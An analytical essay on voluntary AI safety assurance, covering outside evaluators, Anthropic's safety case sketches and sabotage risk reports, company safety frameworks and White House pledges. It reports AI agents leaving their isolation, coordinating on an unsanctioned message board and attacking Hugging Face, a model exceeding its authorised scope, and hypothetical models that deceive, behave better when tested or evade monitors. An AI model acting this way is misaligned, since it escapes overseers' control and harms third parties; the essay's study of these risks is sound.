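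Accenture may not be more dependent than METR. A large consulting firm with many clients could survive losing one, whereas a small non-profit that studies unreleased models needs the few companies that have them. Accenture also has a reputation to protect. The clearer difference is that METR published its ties, so readers can take them into account. People who read only the press releases about Accenture would not know there were ties to consider. They would also need to know whether Accenture can publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes, and whether Anthropic can end the arrangement in response.

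OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in a similar setup. Rubio-Licht writes that OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. A legal duty would secure access, but an evaluator that the company chose and paid would still have reason to please it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants channels for reporting failed checks to outsiders and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find.

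### When evaluators publish bad news

Despite these pressures, evaluators do publish findings that embarrass companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR investigated and publicly reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

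SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol also gives a result that customers could not have got from OpenAI. SecureBio tested whether the model refused dangerous biology requests while still answering harmless ones. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports that Sol responded safely to about 94% of the most severe biology requests in its own tests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the requests differed and a model can respond safely without refusing. Still, someone who saw only OpenAI's figure would think better of Sol's safeguards than someone who saw both.

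A third case comes from the security company Irregular, which tested Astra's hacking skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". OpenAI's section on Irregular's work reports many of the same results, such as Astra solving 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solving 34, but leaves out that judgement.

Several conditions seem to have made these publications possible. All three evaluators published under their own names instead of relying on the company's summary. METR took no fee from AI companies. SecureBio ran its refusal test after OpenAI had begun a limited release, so the result could not delay the launch. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack in July, so OpenAI could not keep it secret and had something to gain from an outside account.

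The kind of bad news an evaluator reports also matters. Irregular's conclusion probably did OpenAI little harm, because OpenAI had already announced that Astra had reached its highest category of hacking risk, and being dangerous in this way also makes a model impressive. A finding that safeguards are weak doesn't improve a company's image, so SecureBio's 66% is better evidence of independence than Irregular's warning. Three published cases show that evaluators can report bad news, but they are not enough to show that evaluators usually do.

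### Whether a stated level of assurance would help

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much confidence each audit can support. They define four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the researchers recommend it as a baseline for all advanced AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more confidential information and examine risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

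Readers need some signal of how thorough an outside test was. Suppose that half of new models have a serious fault, that a deep audit finds 80% of such faults and a four-day test finds 30%, and that neither raises false alarms. If the deep audit finds nothing, a reader should be 83% sure that the model has no serious fault. If the four-day test finds nothing, she should be only 59% sure. A reader who is told only that "outside experts found no serious problem", and who thinks the two kinds of testing are equally common, will be 69% sure in both cases, so she will trust the briefly tested model too much and the audited one too little. The company that paid for the audit gets no extra credit, so it has less reason to pay for one next time.

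The proposed levels would distinguish a company-wide audit from a test of one model, but they would do less to distinguish a four-day test from a four-week one. If a four-day test qualified for level 1, it would carry the same label as the best evaluations now available. If it didn't qualify, it would carry no label, and few readers would notice. The numbers could also confuse people. "Level 1" might sound like the top grade, and "level 2" might sound like a verdict on the model, though it describes only how closely the auditors looked.

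Brundage illustrates this last difficulty with a comparison in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Independent laboratories test a vacuum cleaner's components, such as its battery, against strict standards to make sure it won't catch fire. Buyers don't need to know how long the test took, because the product had to meet the standard. AI models have no such standard to meet, so an assurance level can show only how much checking took place.

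Somebody also has to check that auditors use the labels honestly. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors. They also want companies to disclose financial relationships with their auditors and to observe cooling-off periods when staff move between the two. These rules would have required Anthropic and Accenture to address their other business. The safeguards are sensible, even though many of the paper's contributors work for evaluation organisations and would gain from a larger market for audits.

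Another proposal is that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions change. Astra illustrates the need for this. SecureBio tested earlier versions of the model for a few days before its release. On 29 September, less than four weeks after the release, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about dots, always-on agents powered by Astra. A reader of the system card cannot easily tell which of SecureBio's findings still apply to an agent that runs all the time.

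Evaluators and companies could disclose the basic facts now. Two sentences beside the scores would be enough to state how many days the evaluator had, which parts of the plan it dropped, and its financial ties. SecureBio had already published the first two facts for Astra, and OpenAI could have copied them into its report.

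## Voluntary safety case sketches and risk reports

Test results alone don't show that a model is safe enough to release. That conclusion needs an argument, which model reports often omit. Since 2024, AI developers have begun to write out the argument, first in sketches about hypothetical models and then in reports about commercial models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk, which leaves open who decides how much risk is unacceptable.

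### Three arguments about an imaginary model

Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* in 2024, before it had defined level 4 of its AI Safety Levels (ASL), a scale of risks and matching precautions. The sketches describe a hypothetical developer that wants to release a model so capable that tests can no longer rule out its causing a catastrophe. Tests also can't rule out sabotage, Anthropic's term for a model interfering with the developer's own safety work. The model might plant subtle flaws in software, behave better in tests than in real use, or approve a dangerous model if the developer used it to check others. A model with these abilities could also undermine the tests meant to detect them.

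Each sketch sets out claims, the evidence for them and the assumptions that connect the two, followed by a list of the sketch's limitations. The evidence is hypothetical. Anthropic imagined experiments, assumed they turned out well, and asked what they would then prove. One sketch relies on monitoring the model's internal activity for warning signs, another on containing a model that may be hostile, and the third on checking whether training rewards deception. Anthropic thought that none of them "fully succeeds" in dealing with sabotage. It set no acceptable level of risk, gave no probabilities and said that nothing in the post was a commitment.

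### One sketch, step by step

The third sketch has the most modest aim, which is to show that one stage of training doesn't make a model deceptive. The developer wants to show this because it needs a model it can trust to monitor other models and grade their tests.

A chatbot first learns to predict huge amounts of text, which enables it to imitate many characters, some of them deceitful. In a later stage, a second program called a preference model scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. This later stage might strengthen the deceitful characters.

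The imaginary developer gives the model a private scratchpad to reason in before it answers, and hides the scratchpad from the preference model. The developer adjusts the model until it deceives between 10% and 90% of the time, so that training could make deception either more or less common. A weaker model that the developer already trusts labels each scratchpad as deceptive or honest. The preference model scores honest answers higher on average, and no type of deception scores better than the average type of honest answer. Deception becomes rarer as training continues.

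| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Before the later stage of training, the model doesn't consistently deceive when it monitors or marks tests | Assumption, which a separate argument would have to establish |
| 2. The scratchpad shows the model's real reasoning | Assumption, which Anthropic lists among the limitations |
| 3. Honest answers score higher, and deception becomes rarer | Invented experimental results |
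| 4. If training doesn't reward deception in the scratchpad, it doesn't reward deception that the model never writes down | Assumption |
| 5. If training made the model more deceptive in real use, deception would also increase during training | Assumption |
| 6. The trained model doesn't consistently deceive in real use | Steps 1 to 5 |

Even if the experiment went perfectly, four of the five premises would still be assumptions. If a reader thinks each of the four is 90% likely to be true, independently of the others, the probability that all four are true is about 66%. The model might be honest even if one of them is false, but any confidence above 66% would need support from outside this argument.

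Anthropic gives reasons to doubt some of the steps. Step 5 could fail if training the model to be helpful also taught it to plan more, and that planning turned into scheming in unfamiliar situations. Step 2 could fail if the adjustments that produced the starting rate of deception also taught the model to write misleading scratchpads.

The argument also does not rule out a model that deceived 1% of the time before this stage of training and still does so afterwards. Anthropic suggests this may be acceptable, because a model that deceives in 1% of the answers it marks can change a test result by at most 1%. But it leaves the justification for accepting such a rate to a full safety case.

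The sketch based on internal warning signs comes closer to a rule for stopping. Its hypothetical developer goes back to a weaker model if the signs appear more than a handful of times while the model is in use. But the developer checks its whole method with a game in which one team builds a misaligned model and another tries to catch it. Anthropic couldn't say what result would count as success. If the builders win one round, and the other team then improves its method and wins every later round, the developer could reasonably call the result a pass or a failure.

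### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic promised in its safety framework to write a fuller document, an "affirmative case", once a model passed a certain capability threshold. In October 2025 the company published a practice version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, about models that customers were already using. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) focused on Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk of sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible".

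They made three general claims about the model: it was unreliable on long, complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide what it was doing on them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They then considered nine ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models or distorting decisions inside a major government.

Bowman and colleagues explained that they called the document a risk report because "safety case" might imply that Anthropic had shown the risk to be below some level fixed in advance, when they were only describing the risk as they saw it. This was an unusually careful choice of words, but a month later FAR.AI used "safety case" in the title of its summary of the lead author's account of the work, Bowman (2025), *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*.

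Anthropic commissioned two reviews of its pilot sabotage risk report, one from an internal team and the other from METR. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, and reserved "critical" for one likely to change the report's main conclusion. METR found no critical issues. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic revised the report in response, and the final version of the review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

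The review also corrected a mistake that outsiders could not have found. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training hadn't penalised the model for writing down suspicious reasoning, because such penalties can teach a model to leave that reasoning out while behaving as before. Anthropic answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but a company can evidently be wrong about how it trained its own model.

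Two of the significant issues concerned the same weakness. METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests, or to conceal bad aims, without reasoning about it in writing, in which case good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR considered this unlikely to create a serious risk, mainly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited, but that argument becomes weaker as models become more capable.

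METR had much better access than most outside evaluators, but the review still depended heavily on Anthropic's cooperation. METR wanted to interview employees to check the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by publication. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power that went into its models. A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic read the review before publication, and METR reports that the company changed nothing. The answers to the checklist remain private, so outsiders have to trust METR's account of them.

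### Sound conclusions, weak support

METR reviewed two more Anthropic documents in the first half of 2026, both about Claude Opus 4.6. It accepted the conclusion of each but criticised the argument.

The first was a sabotage report that Anthropic published in February, shortly after it released Opus 4.6. In March METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR also said its confidence depended partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

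The second was part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Like the model's system card, the report relied on an internal survey. METR objected that the sample was small, the possible answers were too coarse, and people are bad at judging such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully replace researchers.

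METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the report to go on. It agreed because, since the release, its own tests had suggested that the model couldn't do such research, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

Weeks of uneventful use can reassure people about a model that is already on sale, but a company doesn't have that evidence when it decides whether to release a more capable model. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would naturally credit the report, but METR's agreement rested on other evidence. The conclusion also soon stopped covering the newest model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the conclusion doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

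### Who sets the threshold and who judges it

Risk managers in other fields decide how much risk they will accept before they measure it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, place this decision in the planning stage, so an organisation can compare its findings with criteria it set beforehand. They find that emerging practice in advanced AI often departs from established risk management and may undermine it.

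Anthropic's risk reports rate risk with phrases such as "very low", and nobody has said what number or event would make such a rating false. METR's 2025 review called the sabotage risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text, apparently without intending a difference. Anthropic later changed its rating from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. Outsiders can see that the risk went up, but they can't tell whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold, or how far it would have to rise before Anthropic held a model back.

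Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's safety framework, took effect on 24 February 2026 and sets the rules for judging these reports. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and some internal ones and explains why the benefits justify the risks. Some staff write the report and others criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate.

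Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, usually hear of the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway.

Outside review became compulsory only for reports that cover a "highly capable" model and that Anthropic has redacted so heavily that readers can't judge the conclusion. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its officers, board or trust decide whether the redactions are that serious. The rules for reviewers are good, though. Reviewers can't have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and they may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But a reviewer who finds the argument inadequate can't stop a release.

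Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment, and says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which companies' arguments are adequate. Anthropic and its critics therefore largely agree on who should judge, but no outside body in the United States has that power yet.

Anthropic can also change the rules. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions since version 3.0, which came out less than five months earlier. Some tightened the rules. For example, the April revision let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's public log of changes (2026).

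Anthropic made other changes just as it was having trouble with the old rules. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the deadline to six months. It later made a larger change to its rules on automated research. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached its entry-level researcher threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

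There are good reasons for both changes, since rushing tests makes them worse and a threshold that only a staff survey can measure isn't very useful. Anthropic also can't have moved the research threshold just to avoid writing about sabotage, because it had already published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 when it wasn't required to. But it replaced the old threshold just as a model approached it, and outsiders who relied on that threshold can't know whether the new one will last any longer.

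### The promise to pause

Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's best-known promise. Earlier versions described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean Anthropic would stop training or deploying such models if its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic's promise was weaker than it sounded. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace an escape clause back to the policy's first version. That version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the clause to cover cases where a competitor was approaching one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent precautions. People who read the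 promise as binding trusted it more than the text justified, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic didn't correct them.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. If it stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive precautions or a pause. Now Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations. One is when it has a clear lead in highly capable models and no strong argument that the risk is contained. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Anthropic itself would judge whether either situation applies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do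 so. A later revision stated explicitly that the company can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy but later warmed to it. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny that an alarming Risk Report will not. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat without copying the new reports. On balance, they would rather the company be honest about what it will do than make a promise it wouldn't keep. Their remaining complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, which they call grading its own homework.

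Anthropic's point about bad incentives is persuasive, and it applies beyond the company's own policy. Any company has an incentive to find that its models fall short of a threshold that carries burdensome consequences. One solution is to remove the consequences, and the other is to have someone outside the company judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. Without that outside judgment, a stricter threshold might only lead to more optimistic measurements.

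### How twelve frameworks scored

Anthropic's framework is probably still among the better ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, before version 3.0 of Anthropic's. This seems to be the study behind the low scores that IBTimes UK reported that month. The researchers, from SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion, so readers can check the scores.

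Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice in the industry on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
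| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could therefore triple the median score without inventing anything new. The achievable score is lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable. Every company scored below 25% on that decision. Their thresholds often depend on words like "severe" and "acceptable", without measurable criteria. For important steps such as pausing, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", and don't make clear who makes the final decision.

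The percentages are less precise than they look, because someone had to choose the weights and, as the researchers acknowledge, scoring involves judgement. They also checked only whether a company had written a commitment down, not how good it was or whether anyone kept it. A careless company with a thorough document would therefore score higher than a careful one with a thin document. Written commitments are still the right thing to measure when asking what outsiders can rely on, because outsiders usually have nothing else.

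The law may encourage companies to promise less, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate compliance document, so breaking its better-known policy might not be a violation.

### A model that OpenAI held back

A company can decide that a model has failed even if it has not published a pass mark. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's own standards in internal tests because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

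This is evidence against the strongest suspicion about voluntary assurance, that the documents never affect a decision. Delaying a flagship model costs a lot of money, and no regulator had ordered the delay. But OpenAI had just had a summer of incidents with runaway agents, including the attack on Hugging Face, so another failure would have been unusually damaging, and the company might have decided differently in a quieter year.

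Outsiders also learned about the decision from the press, and they don't know what result would have been good enough. By December OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company may have fixed the problem, or it may have relaxed the standard. If OpenAI had published the test and the required score before it shelved GPT-6.1, anyone could have compared the two models.

### The use of sketches and the trouble with the label

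The best argument for publishing incomplete safety cases is that readers can see which steps are weak while there is still time to work on them. The third sketch, for example, depends on whether a scratchpad reflects a model's real reasoning, and researchers can study that question. The UK institute gave Anthropic several rounds of comments on the sketches, which would have been harder if only a few employees had known the reasoning.

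A company also learns from writing these documents, whether or not any outsider reads or believes them. The pilot report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and ran to 60 pages. According to FAR.AI's account of Bowman's experience, work on real products exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. Bowman and colleagues say the work led Anthropic to change how it trains models, partly to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor.

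None of this requires the term "safety case", which carries a meaning from other industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the AI documents with those of safety-critical industries, including some where a regulator can reject the argument. Readers who know that history, or have only heard that nuclear plants need safety cases, may assume that an AI safety case has passed the same scrutiny. Having a regulator doesn't guarantee a sound safety case, as the Nimrod aircraft's showed, but much of the term's authority comes from the regulator's power to refuse one.

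Anthropic has mostly been careful with the term "safety case". It called its first documents sketches, warned readers that the evidence was hypothetical, and used "risk report" when it wrote about real models. The term is spreading anyway because it is familiar and sounds rigorous. OpenAI adopted it in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A company could avoid claiming unearned authority by stating on the first page who outside the company has the power to reject the document, though at present most would have to say that nobody does.

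## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

The leading American AI developers have made joint safety promises at the White House twice, to President Biden in 2023 and alongside President Trump in September 2026. A president's involvement gives these promises more weight than a company's own policy has, but no law backs them. Researchers have had time to check whether the companies kept the 2023 promises.

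### Eight commitments on three pages

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September. When Apple joined in July 2024, the White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) that this was "further cementing" the commitments as cornerstones of responsible AI innovation.

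The companies made eight commitments. They would test their models for dangers with the help of outside experts, share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard the weights of unreleased models against theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. They promised to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

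The text ran to three pages, and no one was assigned to check compliance. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company whose new model matched GPT-4 had promised nothing about it. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

### What sixteen companies could show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., August 2025) was the first comprehensive check of whether companies had kept their commitments. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted from the original text, and scored each of the 16 companies yes or no on every one. A yes required evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 items and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled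 the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, ahead of Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied widely by commitment.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 55% |
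| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models for dangers | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for protecting weights differ because the researchers scored Palantir inconsistently. It gets zero in their text, for an average of 17%, and full marks in their table, for an average of 23%. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published no evidence that they kept the promise.

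The low score for testing is more worrying for anyone who relies on the companies to find dangers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered every kind of danger on the list. They were also the only companies credited with sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements in 2024.

The 92%, on the other hand, overstates the companies' performance because half of them made no audio or image models and got full marks automatically. Without those 32 automatic points, the overall average would be about 50%. All sixteen also earned a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute ran, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members shared information about risks there.

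### What public evidence can and can't measure

A company may get a no because it did nothing, or because it did the work and published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish evidence. Companies can have good reason to keep quiet about how they protect model weights, so the score on the commitment to protect them probably understates how well companies do so. But for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company had published enough to earn a yes, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves.

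The method could also be too generous, because the researchers accepted companies' own accounts and gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the pledge. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Some promises were so vague that almost any score could be disputed. For instance, the companies had committed "generally" to advancing privacy, and nobody had defined what would count.

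The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because there is no comparable measurement from before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the second group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies may already have been doing much of what they promised.

Some companies relied on their own interpretation of their promises when they declared that they had kept them. Meta counted publishing facts about its models as sharing information with others, and Salesforce cited a reward programme for reporting flaws without specifying that it covered AI. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that matches its actions to each promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories could publish a similar report six months after signing. Without one, a signature was weak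 evidence of compliance, since OpenAI and Apple signed essentially the same text but scored 70 percentage points apart.

### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. All of their companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments under Biden. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign the accord, although both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

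The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems.
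2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal and outside checkers and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Companies that train dangerous models ought to have all four, and the text is more specific than most of the 2023 commitments. However, the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company designs a monitor to catch one in ten attempts to misuse its model, and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitor operates as intended. The Accord sets no minimum for how well controls must work, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not establish a common, government-appointed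 auditor or specify a single method of testing. The companies agreed to meet and work out standards themselves.

The audit reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes publishing them. In this respect the Accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments, which included public reports on models. Researchers scoring the six companies in 2028 might have less public evidence than Wang and colleagues had.

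Trump described the Accord as "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it is not legally enforceable. An Associated Press headline reported him as saying that the companies had agreed to "self-police", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A moral obligation can still have some force, since six executives put their names to a public promise beside the president, and a company caught without an outside auditor would face awkward questions. But that pressure works only when outsiders can see the breach, and they would have trouble detecting a weak audit or a board committee that never meets.

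One declared aim of the accord was greater public confidence, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that the commitments "should give people more confidence" that each lab's technology would work as intended. In a television interview on the day of the signing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted his company to be able to make "very confident safety cases and claims", which he thought would leave people less anxious (quoted in Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

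The Accord justifies some extra confidence that the six companies will hire outside auditors. It gives little reason to think their models are safer, because a company with poor controls could also have signed it. Audits might provide such a reason later, if the public learns what the auditors found.

### What happened to binding bills

Congress was considering binding rules in the same weeks. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to fast-track a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to build in a "kill switch", which the companies would control. The request needed unanimous consent, and another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee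 to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

The main bipartisan effort had also stalled. Its leaders were Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Both told Everett and Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the committee would not act before the November elections. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement.

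Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, wanted Congress to set safety standards by the end of the year. In an interview for Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he complained that much of the Cruz and Klobuchar bill dealt with reporting incidents after they happen. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported on 1 October, two days after the signing, that his own AI safety bill had then failed because a Republican objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson, who appeared with Trump and the executives on 29 September, pledged "steady hands" but no legislation.

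The dates show that the Accord did not block two of the three bills. Paul objected thirteen days before the signing, and Everett and Gold published their story at 4:43 a.m. on the day of the signing, before Trump and the executives met for lunch. The Accord could have affected only Warner's bill, which already faced strong Republican resistance. According to the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" on 14 September. His opposition to binding rules probably explains both why the Accord was voluntary and why the bills were blocked.

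### Whether a pledge lowers the demand for law

The worry about displacement doesn't depend on these three bills. People who see companies dealing with a problem may decide that a law is unnecessary, and companies that expect this have a reason to volunteer. Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, described in a 2019 article for its business school how firms signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are solving the problem themselves, so that investing in onerous regulation looks pointless.

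*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model of a firm that can regulate itself, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator that may or may not exist. Without a regulator, the option to self-regulate leaves the firm worse off, because activists will keep up a costly boycott to make it do so. With a regulator, the option helps the firm, which uses it to head off public rules, and activists then use boycotts to bring those rules closer. The motive to pre-empt regulation therefore depends on a credible threat of law. That threat was weak in Washington in September 2026, so pre-emption is a less convincing explanation of the Accord than of a pledge made while Congress was about to vote.

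The best direct evidence that a pledge can reduce the demand for law comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), which reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

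Activists and officials reacted in the same direction as ordinary voters, which is surprising because one might expect people who follow an issue closely to be less swayed by a modest gesture. But they were answering a survey, without the lobbying and news coverage that surround a real bill. The finding about full participation also suggests that the Accord would have a weaker effect, because Microsoft and Amazon stayed out. A pledge with the same content would be more dangerous in this respect if every large developer signed it.

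Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, which discusses Malhotra and his colleagues' work, reports two studies of how people respond when companies announce changes to their practices. The announcements could increase support for a law requiring the same changes, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. One explanation is that an announcement alerts people to a problem they had overlooked. The Accord could persuade some people that AI companies are managing the risks, while others may wonder why safe products need four layers of controls.

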